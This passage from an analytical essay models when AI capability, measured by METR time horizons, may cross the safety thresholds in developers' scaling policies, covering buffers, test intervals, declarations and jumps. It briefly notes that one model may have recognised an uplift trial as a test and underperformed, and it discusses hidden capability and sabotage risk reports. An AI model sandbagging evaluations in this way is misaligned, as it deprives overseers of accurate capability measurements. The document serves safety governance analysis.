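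The earlier reading can also help improve the central estimate. Adding 0.6 doublings to its five hours gives about 7.5 hours. If the old and new readings are equally uncertain, weighting them equally gives a combined estimate of about 9.5 hours. With independent errors, the standard deviation would fall from 0.9 to about 0.7. But the real gain is smaller because METR tested both models on largely the same tasks, and tasks that overstate one model's ability probably overstate the other's.

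A better distribution has two parts. The first is a bell curve for what the model can do under test conditions, centred somewhere between 8 and 12 hours. The second is an amount of hidden capability, which is never negative. The exponential distribution is a natural choice for the second part because a constant test sensitivity produces that shape. The table below shows the effect if the threshold is exactly 96 hours, using a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings for the first part and invented averages for the second.

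| Starting distribution for capability | Chance of being within 0.7 doublings of the threshold or past it | Chance of being past it already |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on 12 hours | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| Bell curve centred on 8.5 hours | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Centred on 8.5 hours, plus hidden capability averaging half a doubling | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Centred on 8.5 hours, plus hidden capability averaging one doubling | 9% | 5% |

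The drift covers 0.7 doublings in three months, so the middle column is roughly the chance of a crossing within that time. In the third row, the lower centre and the hidden capability offset each other, so the mean is still 12 hours. But the three-month risk is three times that of the simple bell curve, and the chance of an undetected crossing is about eight times as high.

Most of the change in the three-month figure comes from the distribution's extra width. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the third row would give 1.5% instead of 2.0% for that figure, and 0.2% instead of 0.5% for the chance of an undetected crossing, so the distribution's shape matters more for the second figure. An analyst who prefers a bell curve can get a usable short-term forecast by widening it, and by shifting its centre if the one-sided errors look larger than the errors in the fit.

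The average amount of hidden capability matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Raising it from half a doubling to a full doubling multiplies the three-month risk by more than four. Bova says the effect of research time on elicitation still has to be measured. Developers know which unreleased models they have, so their planners can remove much of this uncertainty, while outsiders have to guess from the gap between past tests and releases.

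## Where the threshold lies and who decides that it is crossed

Better tests would remove only part of the uncertainty about the distance to the threshold, because the threshold's location is uncertain too. In the running example, the standard deviation of 1.5 doublings combines an error of 0.9 doublings in measured capability with an error of 1.2 doublings in the threshold's location. The second error means there is about a two-thirds chance that the threshold lies between 42 and 221 hours. Perfect tests would lower the chance of a crossing within three months from 5% to about 3%. Knowing the threshold exactly, but with today's tests, would lower it from 5% to less than 1%.

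### How three developers word their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy with capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. The table paraphrases the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Google DeepMind column follows the September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, as reproduced in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has two levels in each area. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

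| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
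| New biological or chemical weapons | Can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | None |
| Cyberattacks | None | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against fairly well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
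| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation doubles the rate of AI progress | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has sped up AI development so much that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

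OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much harm would result. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic had postponed setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026.

The developers also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021, whereas Anthropic's baseline for its new-weapons threshold is a world with the best AI models of 2023. The amount of harm required also varies. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's law on frontier AI sets a lower threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of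 damage.

### From words to a measured level

To turn "significantly help" into a point on a scale, an analyst has to decide who gets the help, what those people could do without it, how to measure the difference, and how large it must be. Anthropic addressed some of these questions with trials that measured how much a model raises people's scores on biological protocols, and treated a doubling as a warning sign. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while evaluators judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so this rise and fall may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial as a test and underperformed. Even a precise result would not establish whether danger begins at a factor of 1.5, 2 or 5.

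Anthropic has itself questioned the wording of its thresholds. In April 2026 it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower biological threshold. It also acknowledged that, on a literal reading of the upper one, "many models already" gave significant help with new weapons, but it considered that reading a poor guide to the risk it had in mind. In May it revised the upper threshold, which now depends on whether a model can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The new wording is more specific, but it still does not correspond to a score on any particular test.

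The AI-research threshold has changed as well. Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could take the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April it clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress. In July it added that constant or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic concedes in the July policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

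Revisions of this kind move the barrier. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, into a checkpoint, because it had decided that the original level did not call for stronger safeguards. When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic tests it further and speeds up preparation of those safeguards, but they are no longer compulsory immediately. Such a change may be justified, but it affects the forecast. If revisions moved the threshold in the running example away by one doubling a year, the net drift would fall from 2.8 doublings a year to 1.8, and the expected crossing would come after 20 months instead of 13. A forecast should therefore refer to a dated version of the policy.

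*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes mapping each threshold to a measurable score on tests of dangerous capability. Developers can then forecast when their models will reach that score and prepare safeguards in time. The score can serve as the barrier in a first-passage model, but it may not match the danger the threshold is meant to mark.

### A common threshold

Two cases from April 2026 show the effect of different thresholds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so no part of it took effect, and any precautions Anthropic took over the model's hacking ability were outside that policy.

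Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every developer and that outsiders could check. For cyberattacks, the threshold would be any complete success on that simulated attack within a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Both models would have crossed it. The rule also needs a fixed number of attempts, because otherwise a developer could affect the outcome by choosing how often to run the test. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

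They could not set a number for biology. An attacker has to get through several stages, from choosing an agent to releasing it. AI helps most with the stages that depend on information, but the practical laboratory stages hold attackers back more. No existing test combines coverage of every stage, room for better scores, and support across companies. Nobody can check the estimates against past attacks either, because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times.

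For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a test of speed. A developer crosses the threshold when its models improve at least five times as fast as a reference rate, measured over at least three months. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the newest model has score C₂ at time t₂ and an earlier one has C₁ at t₁, the test is

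[(C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)] / r₀ ≥ 5, with t₂ − t₁ at least three months,

where r₀ is the developer's rate of improvement in a fixed past period. The period has to stay fixed because, if recent progress counted towards the reference rate, steady acceleration would keep raising it and might never trigger the test.

Mythos Preview scored 161, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier, a gain of 43.6 points a year. The reference rate, from two Claude models of 2024 and early 2025, was 16.4 points a year, so Anthropic's progress was 2.66 times as fast. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

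The factor of five comes from OpenAI's Critical level, and Anterola and colleagues show how it relates to Anthropic's doubling. Three months at five times the reference rate adds four extra quarters of normal progress, or one year's worth, and so does a year at twice the reference rate. But a developer can meet one test without meeting the other. At a steady 2.66 times the reference rate, it would gain an extra year of progress in about seven months and exceed Anthropic's rate of two, but would never reach OpenAI's five. Anterola and colleagues intend their threshold as a minimum that every company could accept, so it is a poor early warning.

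The result also depends on release dates, because outsiders seldom know when a model was ready inside the company. A developer that held a model back would appear to progress more slowly than it did. The test cannot show whether the acceleration came from AI or from buying more computing power, though Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may call for precautions whatever its cause.

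A threshold of this kind is also hard to use in a barrier model because it concerns how fast capability is changing, while the time horizon measures the level of capability. The running example assumes a constant drift, so it can never predict that a threshold defined as a rise in drift will be crossed. An analyst would have to model the drift itself as the quantity that moves toward the threshold, and estimate how it responds to automation.

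### Decisions made under doubt

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep the lower level of safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under such a rule, doubt is enough to require stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed the lower biological threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. Later that year, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution. Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level.

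By August 2026, OpenAI faced the same question about its highest cyber level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that tests over a few days showed large advances in Astra, a model still in development. The company concluded it could not rule out the Critical level and announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's uses as an agent, including in training. The 2025 framework called for halting further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's partial pause was milder, but the company had not concluded that Astra had reached that level.

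In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only after a crossing.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, uses Anthropic's securities filings to trace how the company came to declare in November 2026 that it had met its AI-research threshold. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it stated that it had met the threshold, and that it based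 this judgement on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

Both statements can be true, because the policy allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met if it either observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress. Zinner explains that expectation matters because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmark results show it, so a company that waited for those results would act too late. However, Anthropic has not published which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders cannot check its forecast. METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that view.

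### Why a declaration date is not a crossing date

A company's declaration that a system has crossed the threshold depends on the system's capability, but also on the company's tests, its standard of proof and sometimes its own forecast. The standard of proof alone can shift the date by more than a year. Suppose two developers have identical systems that advance by 2.8 doublings a year, and both use tests with a standard error of 0.9 doublings. The first declares a crossing as soon as it can no longer rule one out with 95% confidence, which happens when the system seems to be 1.5 doublings short of the threshold. The second waits until it is 95% confident that the system has crossed. The first will typically declare a crossing about six months before it happens, and the second about six months after.

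An analyst who treated these dates as crossing dates would wrongly conclude that the first developer was far ahead. If one developer became more cautious between two thresholds, its declarations would come closer together, making progress appear to speed up. A declaration based on expected progress, such as Anthropic's, is better treated as an informed forecast than as an observed crossing.

A company's own leaders usually decide whether a threshold has been crossed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve the assessment if its argument relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the leadership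 can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review if it concludes that a model has crossed the AI-research threshold and the public version of its risk report omits important information. The trust can also ask for a review, and Anthropic can invite one voluntarily, but otherwise the outside check depends on the company's own conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 risk report that covers automated research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also announced plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. Its policy recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, which would make declarations by different companies easier to compare.

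### Safety buffers and test intervals

To have safeguards in place before its system crosses the threshold, a developer has to act while the system is still some distance short of it, and that distance is the *safety buffer*. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. To give warning, the policy called for a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. It also called for tests every three months.

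Anthropic later changed both rules. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on rough estimates. The new version of the policy dropped the figure and called for tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after the main training. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because testing every three months had left teams too little time to improve the tests.

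The July 2026 policy has no numerical buffer. It requires a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, the analysis is due within 30 days. In six months, the system in the running example would advance by 1.4 doublings.

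Measuring the interval between tests in effective compute has an advantage over measuring it in months. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that capability will not jump as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, but it does not assume that capability will grow gradually over calendar time, because AI could speed up research. In an example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months. If progress doubled, as the policy defines doubling, the same increase would take less than four months. A rule based on compute would then bring the next test forward, but a six-month rule would not.

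How often a developer needs to test depends on its buffer, the distance from the threshold at which it strengthens its safeguards. Suppose it does this as soon as a test shows its best system within one doubling of the threshold. The worst case is a result just outside the buffer, because the developer then does nothing until the next test. With a drift of 2.8 doublings a year and a volatility of 0.5, the first-passage formula gives a 14% chance that the system crosses the threshold within three months of such a result. To keep the chance below 5%, the developer has to test every 11 weeks. If progress were twice as fast, the developer would have to test about every six and a half weeks.

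This assumes exact tests. If the result has a standard error of 0.9 doublings, a system that seems to be one doubling short has a 13% chance of being past the threshold already, so testing more often cannot bring the chance of an unnoticed crossing below 5%. The developer needs a larger buffer instead, and the table shows the size that would keep the chance at 5%.

| Time between tests | Buffer with exact tests, in doublings | Buffer with an error of 0.9 doublings |
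|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.0 |

With imperfect tests every six months, the buffer has to be three doublings, the entire distance from 12 hours to 96 in the running example. The developer would have had to strengthen its safeguards in February 2026, about 13 months before the expected crossing. Even monthly tests would need a buffer of 1.8 doublings, because testing more often does not correct an error that every test shares. Combining results from different kinds of tests could reduce that error and allow a smaller buffer.

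The interval also has to include the time needed to run the tests and install safeguards. A developer that tests every three months and needs another three months to prepare should use the six-month row. These buffers don't account for uncertainty about where the threshold lies. Including the error of 1.2 doublings given at the start of this section raises the buffer for tests every three months from 2.3 to 3.2 doublings.

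### A single barrier or a gradual rise in danger

Danger may grow with capability without any sharp boundary. Anthropic stopped defining each set of tests one level ahead partly because it believed capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is supported by the calculations of Anterola and colleagues, which multiply the number of attempted cyberattacks by the chance of success and the damage per success. All three can change gradually as models improve, so the total can too.

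The danger also depends on who can use a model. One analysis gives a central estimate that the most advanced models of mid-2026 would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks if anyone could use them through a public service, far above its reference level of $1 billion. If only the developer's own staff could use them, the added damage would be clearly below $1 billion. These figures rest largely on the analysis's own assumptions and leave out AI's help to defenders, so the exact amounts are unreliable. But a developer can evidently cross a threshold defined by harm just by widening access to a model it already has.

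If danger rises gradually with capability, a model with a single barrier leaves out the harm from systems just below the barrier and understates the harm from systems well above it. Suppose, using invented rates, that the yearly rate of serious harm is 10% when a system reaches the 96-hour threshold, and that this rate doubles with each doubling of capability, both before and after that point. In the running example with a known distance, the chance of serious harm is then about 4% before the system reaches the threshold and 11% within eighteen months. With no possibility of harm below the threshold and a constant rate of 10% a year above it, the chances would be zero and about 4%.

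The case for a fixed threshold is that a company must decide whether to restrict access to a model, and a level chosen in advance makes that decision harder to put off when a profitable model is ready. Outsiders can also check whether the company has kept to it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

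Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of Anthropic but warned of drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not depend on the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make a model much more dangerous without changing its loss. An easily measured limit can therefore be a poor guide to danger, although thresholds based on danger itself can be hard to measure.

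A fixed threshold is still useful for deciding when to act even if danger rises gradually, provided that nobody assumes systems just below it are safe. Several thresholds are better than one because the developer can strengthen its safeguards in stages and check the forecast against the earlier crossings. Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, and OpenAI already has two levels. In the running example, thresholds at 24, 48 and 96 hours would have expected crossings after about 4, 9 and 13 months, so the developer could check the forecast twice before the system reached the third level. Estimating the harm itself requires a rate that rises with capability and depends on access to the model, instead of a single crossing date.

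## How fast and how smoothly capability moves

The running example assumes a drift of 2.8 doublings a year, a volatility of 0.5, and no jumps in capability. The safety buffers calculated from it depend on all three assumptions. The record of time horizons gives fairly good evidence about the drift, but much weaker evidence about the volatility and the absence of jumps.

### The average speed depends on the starting year

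When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it recalculated how quickly the horizon of the best models had been doubling, and the result depended on which years were included. The last two columns of the table show what each speed implies for the running example, where the distance is known to be three doublings.

| Period | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Expected crossing | Chance of crossing within a year |
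|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 1.9 | 19 months | 1% |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 13 months | 38% |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 9 months | 99% |

For the whole record, METR gives a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days for the doubling time, calculated with the older tasks. For the period since 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days. Across that range alone, the chance of a crossing within a year ranges from 8% to 82%. An analyst who can't decide between the three periods needs to treat the drift as uncertain. A normal distribution with a mean of 2.8 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.7 covers the rates from all three periods, since 95% of it lies between 1.4 and 4.2.

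The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With the older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131, because the new tasks lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones. Capability may also grow at different speeds in other kinds of work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) mentions a separate set of real programming problems on which the doubling time was under three months.

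Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated speed of progress less than the estimated level of capability. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every horizon estimate is twice as long as it should be, the whole trend line moves up by one doubling but keeps its slope. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, an untested possibility that would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the slope.

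Whether the faster pace of progress that began around 2024 will last depends partly on what caused it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes the change partly to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Developers could expand this stage quickly while it used little of their computing power. The post forecasts that doublings will slow from every 3.5 months to every seven in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of that power.

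The figures for late 2026 show no such slowdown yet. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. A year of seven-month doublings would have taken the best models to about 16 hours, and a year of 3.5-month doublings to about 54. They reached about a working week, or 40 hours, according to Faisal's account of METR's November 2026 measurements. That is three doublings in a year, close to the running example's drift, although the five-hour and 40-hour figures come from different task sets and the 40-hour figure is rounded.

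### Evidence of acceleration

In November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

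The figure was only 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The 1.4 figure seems more relevant to a forecast of when the best system from any developer crosses a threshold.

Multiplying the drift by either figure would be a mistake, because a faster rise in index points evidently need not mean an equally faster rise in doublings of the horizon. The base period for METR's comparison lies mostly within the years when horizons doubled every 89 days. If that growth had then sped up by a factor of 1.4, the best models' horizons would have gone from five hours to about 270 in a year, instead of to 40. The 89-day figure comes from few models, and the new tasks may measure something slightly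 different, but the gap between 270 and 40 hours is large.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

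Compounding has a smaller effect on the running example because its threshold is only three doublings away. If the drift starts at 2.8 doublings a year and itself doubles every year, the expected crossing comes after a little under ten months instead of thirteen. Compounding shortens the expected time to more distant thresholds by more, because the speed has longer to build up.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares two effects of a small gain in AI's research ability. The gain makes the next round of research more productive, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries. If the first effect is larger, gains amplify from one generation of models to the next. A developer can progress quickly without reaching that point, for instance by buying more computers. It can also pass that point before any acceleration is visible, because each gain takes time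 to feed back into research through a new model. So the slope of a benchmark chart alone can't establish whether a developer's gains are amplifying.

### Curves that agree about the past

One way to look for acceleration is to fit different curves to the horizon data. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis from early 2026, estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, and tries four curves for how ability changes over time. All four predict the task results about equally well. The table shows the mean date when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

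| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (steady doublings) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

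The linear curve has a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same as in the running example. Its one-month date is ten months later than the quadratic curve's, and the gap grows to two and a half years for the more distant threshold. Another curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Fitting it to the data barely changed the date assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

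The intervals are too narrow, as the author says, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. Requiring 80% success on a randomly chosen month-long task delays the linear date to October 2030. METR staff disputed the size of this effect in the comments. One of them had built a similar model with far longer 80% horizons, and suspected that the reanalysis wrongly treated rough guesses of task length as real differences in difficulty.

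METR's staff also pointed out that the data go back to 2019, and that the steady trend and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the full record best. The author then added the older models. The four curves still had similar scores, but no single smooth curve fit the bend around 2024 well.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's original data and concluded that a plateau was plausible. The growth to about 40 hours is evidence against a plateau near 2025 levels, but it doesn't rule out a higher one, because an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it begins to bend.

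The November 2026 measurements by Kinniment and colleagues are relevant to the one-month dates, but an analyst first has to know how many hours count as a month. If a month means all 730 hours, day and night, tracing the linear curve back from September 2028 gives a horizon of about three hours in November 2025. A working month of 167 hours gives 42 minutes, far below anything the best models scored at that time. The dates must therefore refer to the 730-hour month.

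Going from 40 hours to 730 takes 4.2 doublings. At 2.8 doublings a year, that takes until about May 2028, which falls inside both the linear and the quadratic interval. At twice the speed, it takes until August 2027, which is consistent only with the accelerating curves. The new data therefore move the steady forecast a few months earlier but don't show which curve is right. They also cover only checkable work, for which Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continued.

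### Separating volatility from measurement error

Measured time horizons scatter around their trend because capability moves unevenly and because METR measures it with error. Only the uneven movement is volatility, so if an analyst counts all the scatter as volatility, the model will predict larger random movements in capability than actually occur.

Statisticians separate the two with a *state-space model*, which has a hidden quantity and noisy readings of it. Let C be a leading model's true capability in doublings, and R the measured value. From one release to the next, Δt years later,

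C(next) = C + μΔt + σ√Δt · ε, and R = C + s · e,

where ε and e are independent standard normal variables and s is the standard error of a reading. A procedure called the Kalman filter then updates the estimate of C with each new reading, giving more weight to precise ones, much as Duffie and Lando's bondholders combine two accounting reports.

The separation works because a real advance lasts and an error does not. If METR overrates one model, the gain leading up to it looks too large and the gain after it too small. Measured gains that tend to alternate in this way are a sign of error. In addition, the variance of a measured gain around the trend is

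σ²Δt + 2s²,

so the part due to volatility grows with the time between releases, while the part due to error stays the same.

Five leading models illustrate this, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of one hour. METR measured the horizons on the January 2026 task set, and the figure for Opus 4.6 is the corrected 12 hours.

| Model | Months since the model above | Doublings expected at 2.8 a year | Doublings measured | Difference |
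|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.7 | 0.39 | 1.01 | +0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 3.7 | 0.86 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.83 | 0.58 | −0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.56 | 1.17 | +0.61 |

The average squared difference is 0.21. If the readings were exact, this would imply a volatility of 0.93 doublings over a year. If each reading has a standard error of 0.25 doublings, the estimated volatility falls to 0.59. If the standard error is 0.32 or more, measurement error alone accounts for the scatter and the estimated volatility is zero.

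When METR changed its testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and the new. Their horizons typically differed by 0.36 doublings, which corresponds to an error of about 0.25 doublings in each measurement. This is a lower limit because it leaves out error from the choice of tasks. The running example's volatility of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guess, but zero or one would be hard to rule out.

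More releases would improve the volatility estimate only slowly. Suppose the true volatility is 0.5 and a leading model appears every three months. With an error of 0.25 per reading, an analyst needs about 30 releases, or seven and a half years, before the standard error of the estimated σ² falls to half the true σ². With an independent error of 0.9, the analyst needs more than a hundred releases. The actual number lies between the two, because METR tests models on mostly the same tasks, so they share some of their errors. Drift and volatility would also both have to stay constant throughout, which is hard to believe given the bend around 2024.

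Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's statistical model does not use release dates. It estimates each horizon separately, and the trend appears only when someone plots the results against time. This makes the trend more convincing, since nothing in the method forces the points onto a line, but it also means the method gives no estimate of volatility.

Volatility matters less here than speed. Doubling the volatility changes the running example's chance of a crossing within a year far less than the choice among METR's three periods does.

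### Jumps

A diffusion process changes continuously, but the public sees AI progress in jumps, only when a developer releases a model. Some of this jumpiness comes from the timing of releases, because capability grows during training and testing before anyone outside hears of it. But capability itself can also jump when a training run goes unusually well or a new method adds a lot at once.

Very large jumps in capability seem to be uncommon. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reported no very large jump so far that year, despite several much bigger training runs and good arguments for expecting a sudden rise to an eight-hour horizon. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

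The clearest example of a jump is in one ability, exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at this, though its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. At the running example's speed, seven months is 1.6 doublings. A diffusion with a volatility of 0.5 would need a fluctuation of more than four standard deviations to gain that much on its trend within half a year. If the estimate is right, hacking ability either fluctuates more than this or sometimes jumps. With a threshold three doublings away, a jump of this size would cut the expected wait from 13 months to six.

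Credit analysts added jumps to their models to explain why sound firms still pay extra yield on short-term debt. In Zhou's *The Term Structure of Credit Spreads with Jump Risk* (2001), a firm's assets mostly move smoothly but occasionally drop at once, so that it can default without warning. Ngom (2019), in *First passage time law for some Lévy processes with compound Poisson*, gives the crossing density for a process of this kind. Jumps arrive at an average rate λ, and F(x) is the probability that a jump is no larger than x. At a known distance d, the hazard at the very start is

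λ · (1 − F(d)),

the rate of jumps times the chance that one jump covers the whole distance. The smooth part of the movement adds nothing, as in the plain diffusion. But the chance of a jump in a short time h is λh, so dividing by h leaves a positive hazard.

Suppose the running example's progress combines a smooth drift of 2.3 doublings a year with a jump every two years on average, and jump sizes are exponentially distributed with a mean of one doubling. The total speed is still 2.8 doublings a year. One jump in twenty exceeds three doublings, so the initial hazard is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5% a year. The chance of a crossing within three months rises from practically zero to 1.2%, partly because a smaller jump can bring the system close enough for drift to carry it across the threshold in that time.

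The risk depends far more on how large the jumps are than on whether there are any. If the same half doubling a year came as ten jumps averaging 0.05 doublings, the three-month risk would be practically zero again. The record contains little evidence about rare large jumps. Even after ten releases in a row without a three-doubling jump, the chance of one at the next release could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

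### Capability that only rises

The gamma process that Lee and Whitmore describe never falls, so it suits a developer that keeps its strongest system. With the same average speed and yearly variance as the running example, it gives a 33% chance of crossing the threshold within a year, compared with 38% for the diffusion. Both give 98% within eighteen months.

A gamma process moves entirely by jumps, so its initial hazard is positive. But with these values nearly all the jumps are tiny, and the hazard when the threshold is three doublings away is about 2 in 10¹⁵ per year. Unless large steps are also plausible, an analyst gains little by replacing the diffusion with a process that only rises.

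Individual abilities can go down, and developers sometimes lower them on purpose. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had removed cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid less than a fifth of the improvement, and hacking ability still rose steeply from one release to the next.

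Such a choice is better modelled as lower drift in one ability than as a random drop. It affects only the developer that makes it.

### A random intelligence explosion

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, combine upward jumps with acceleration. Their model is of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research and progress keeps speeding up. Improvements, or "ideas", arrive at random times. Each multiplies capability A by 1 + h, and ideas arrive at a rate proportional to A^ε. If ε is positive, the waits get shorter on average, and infinitely many ideas arrive in a finite time. That moment is the explosion time:

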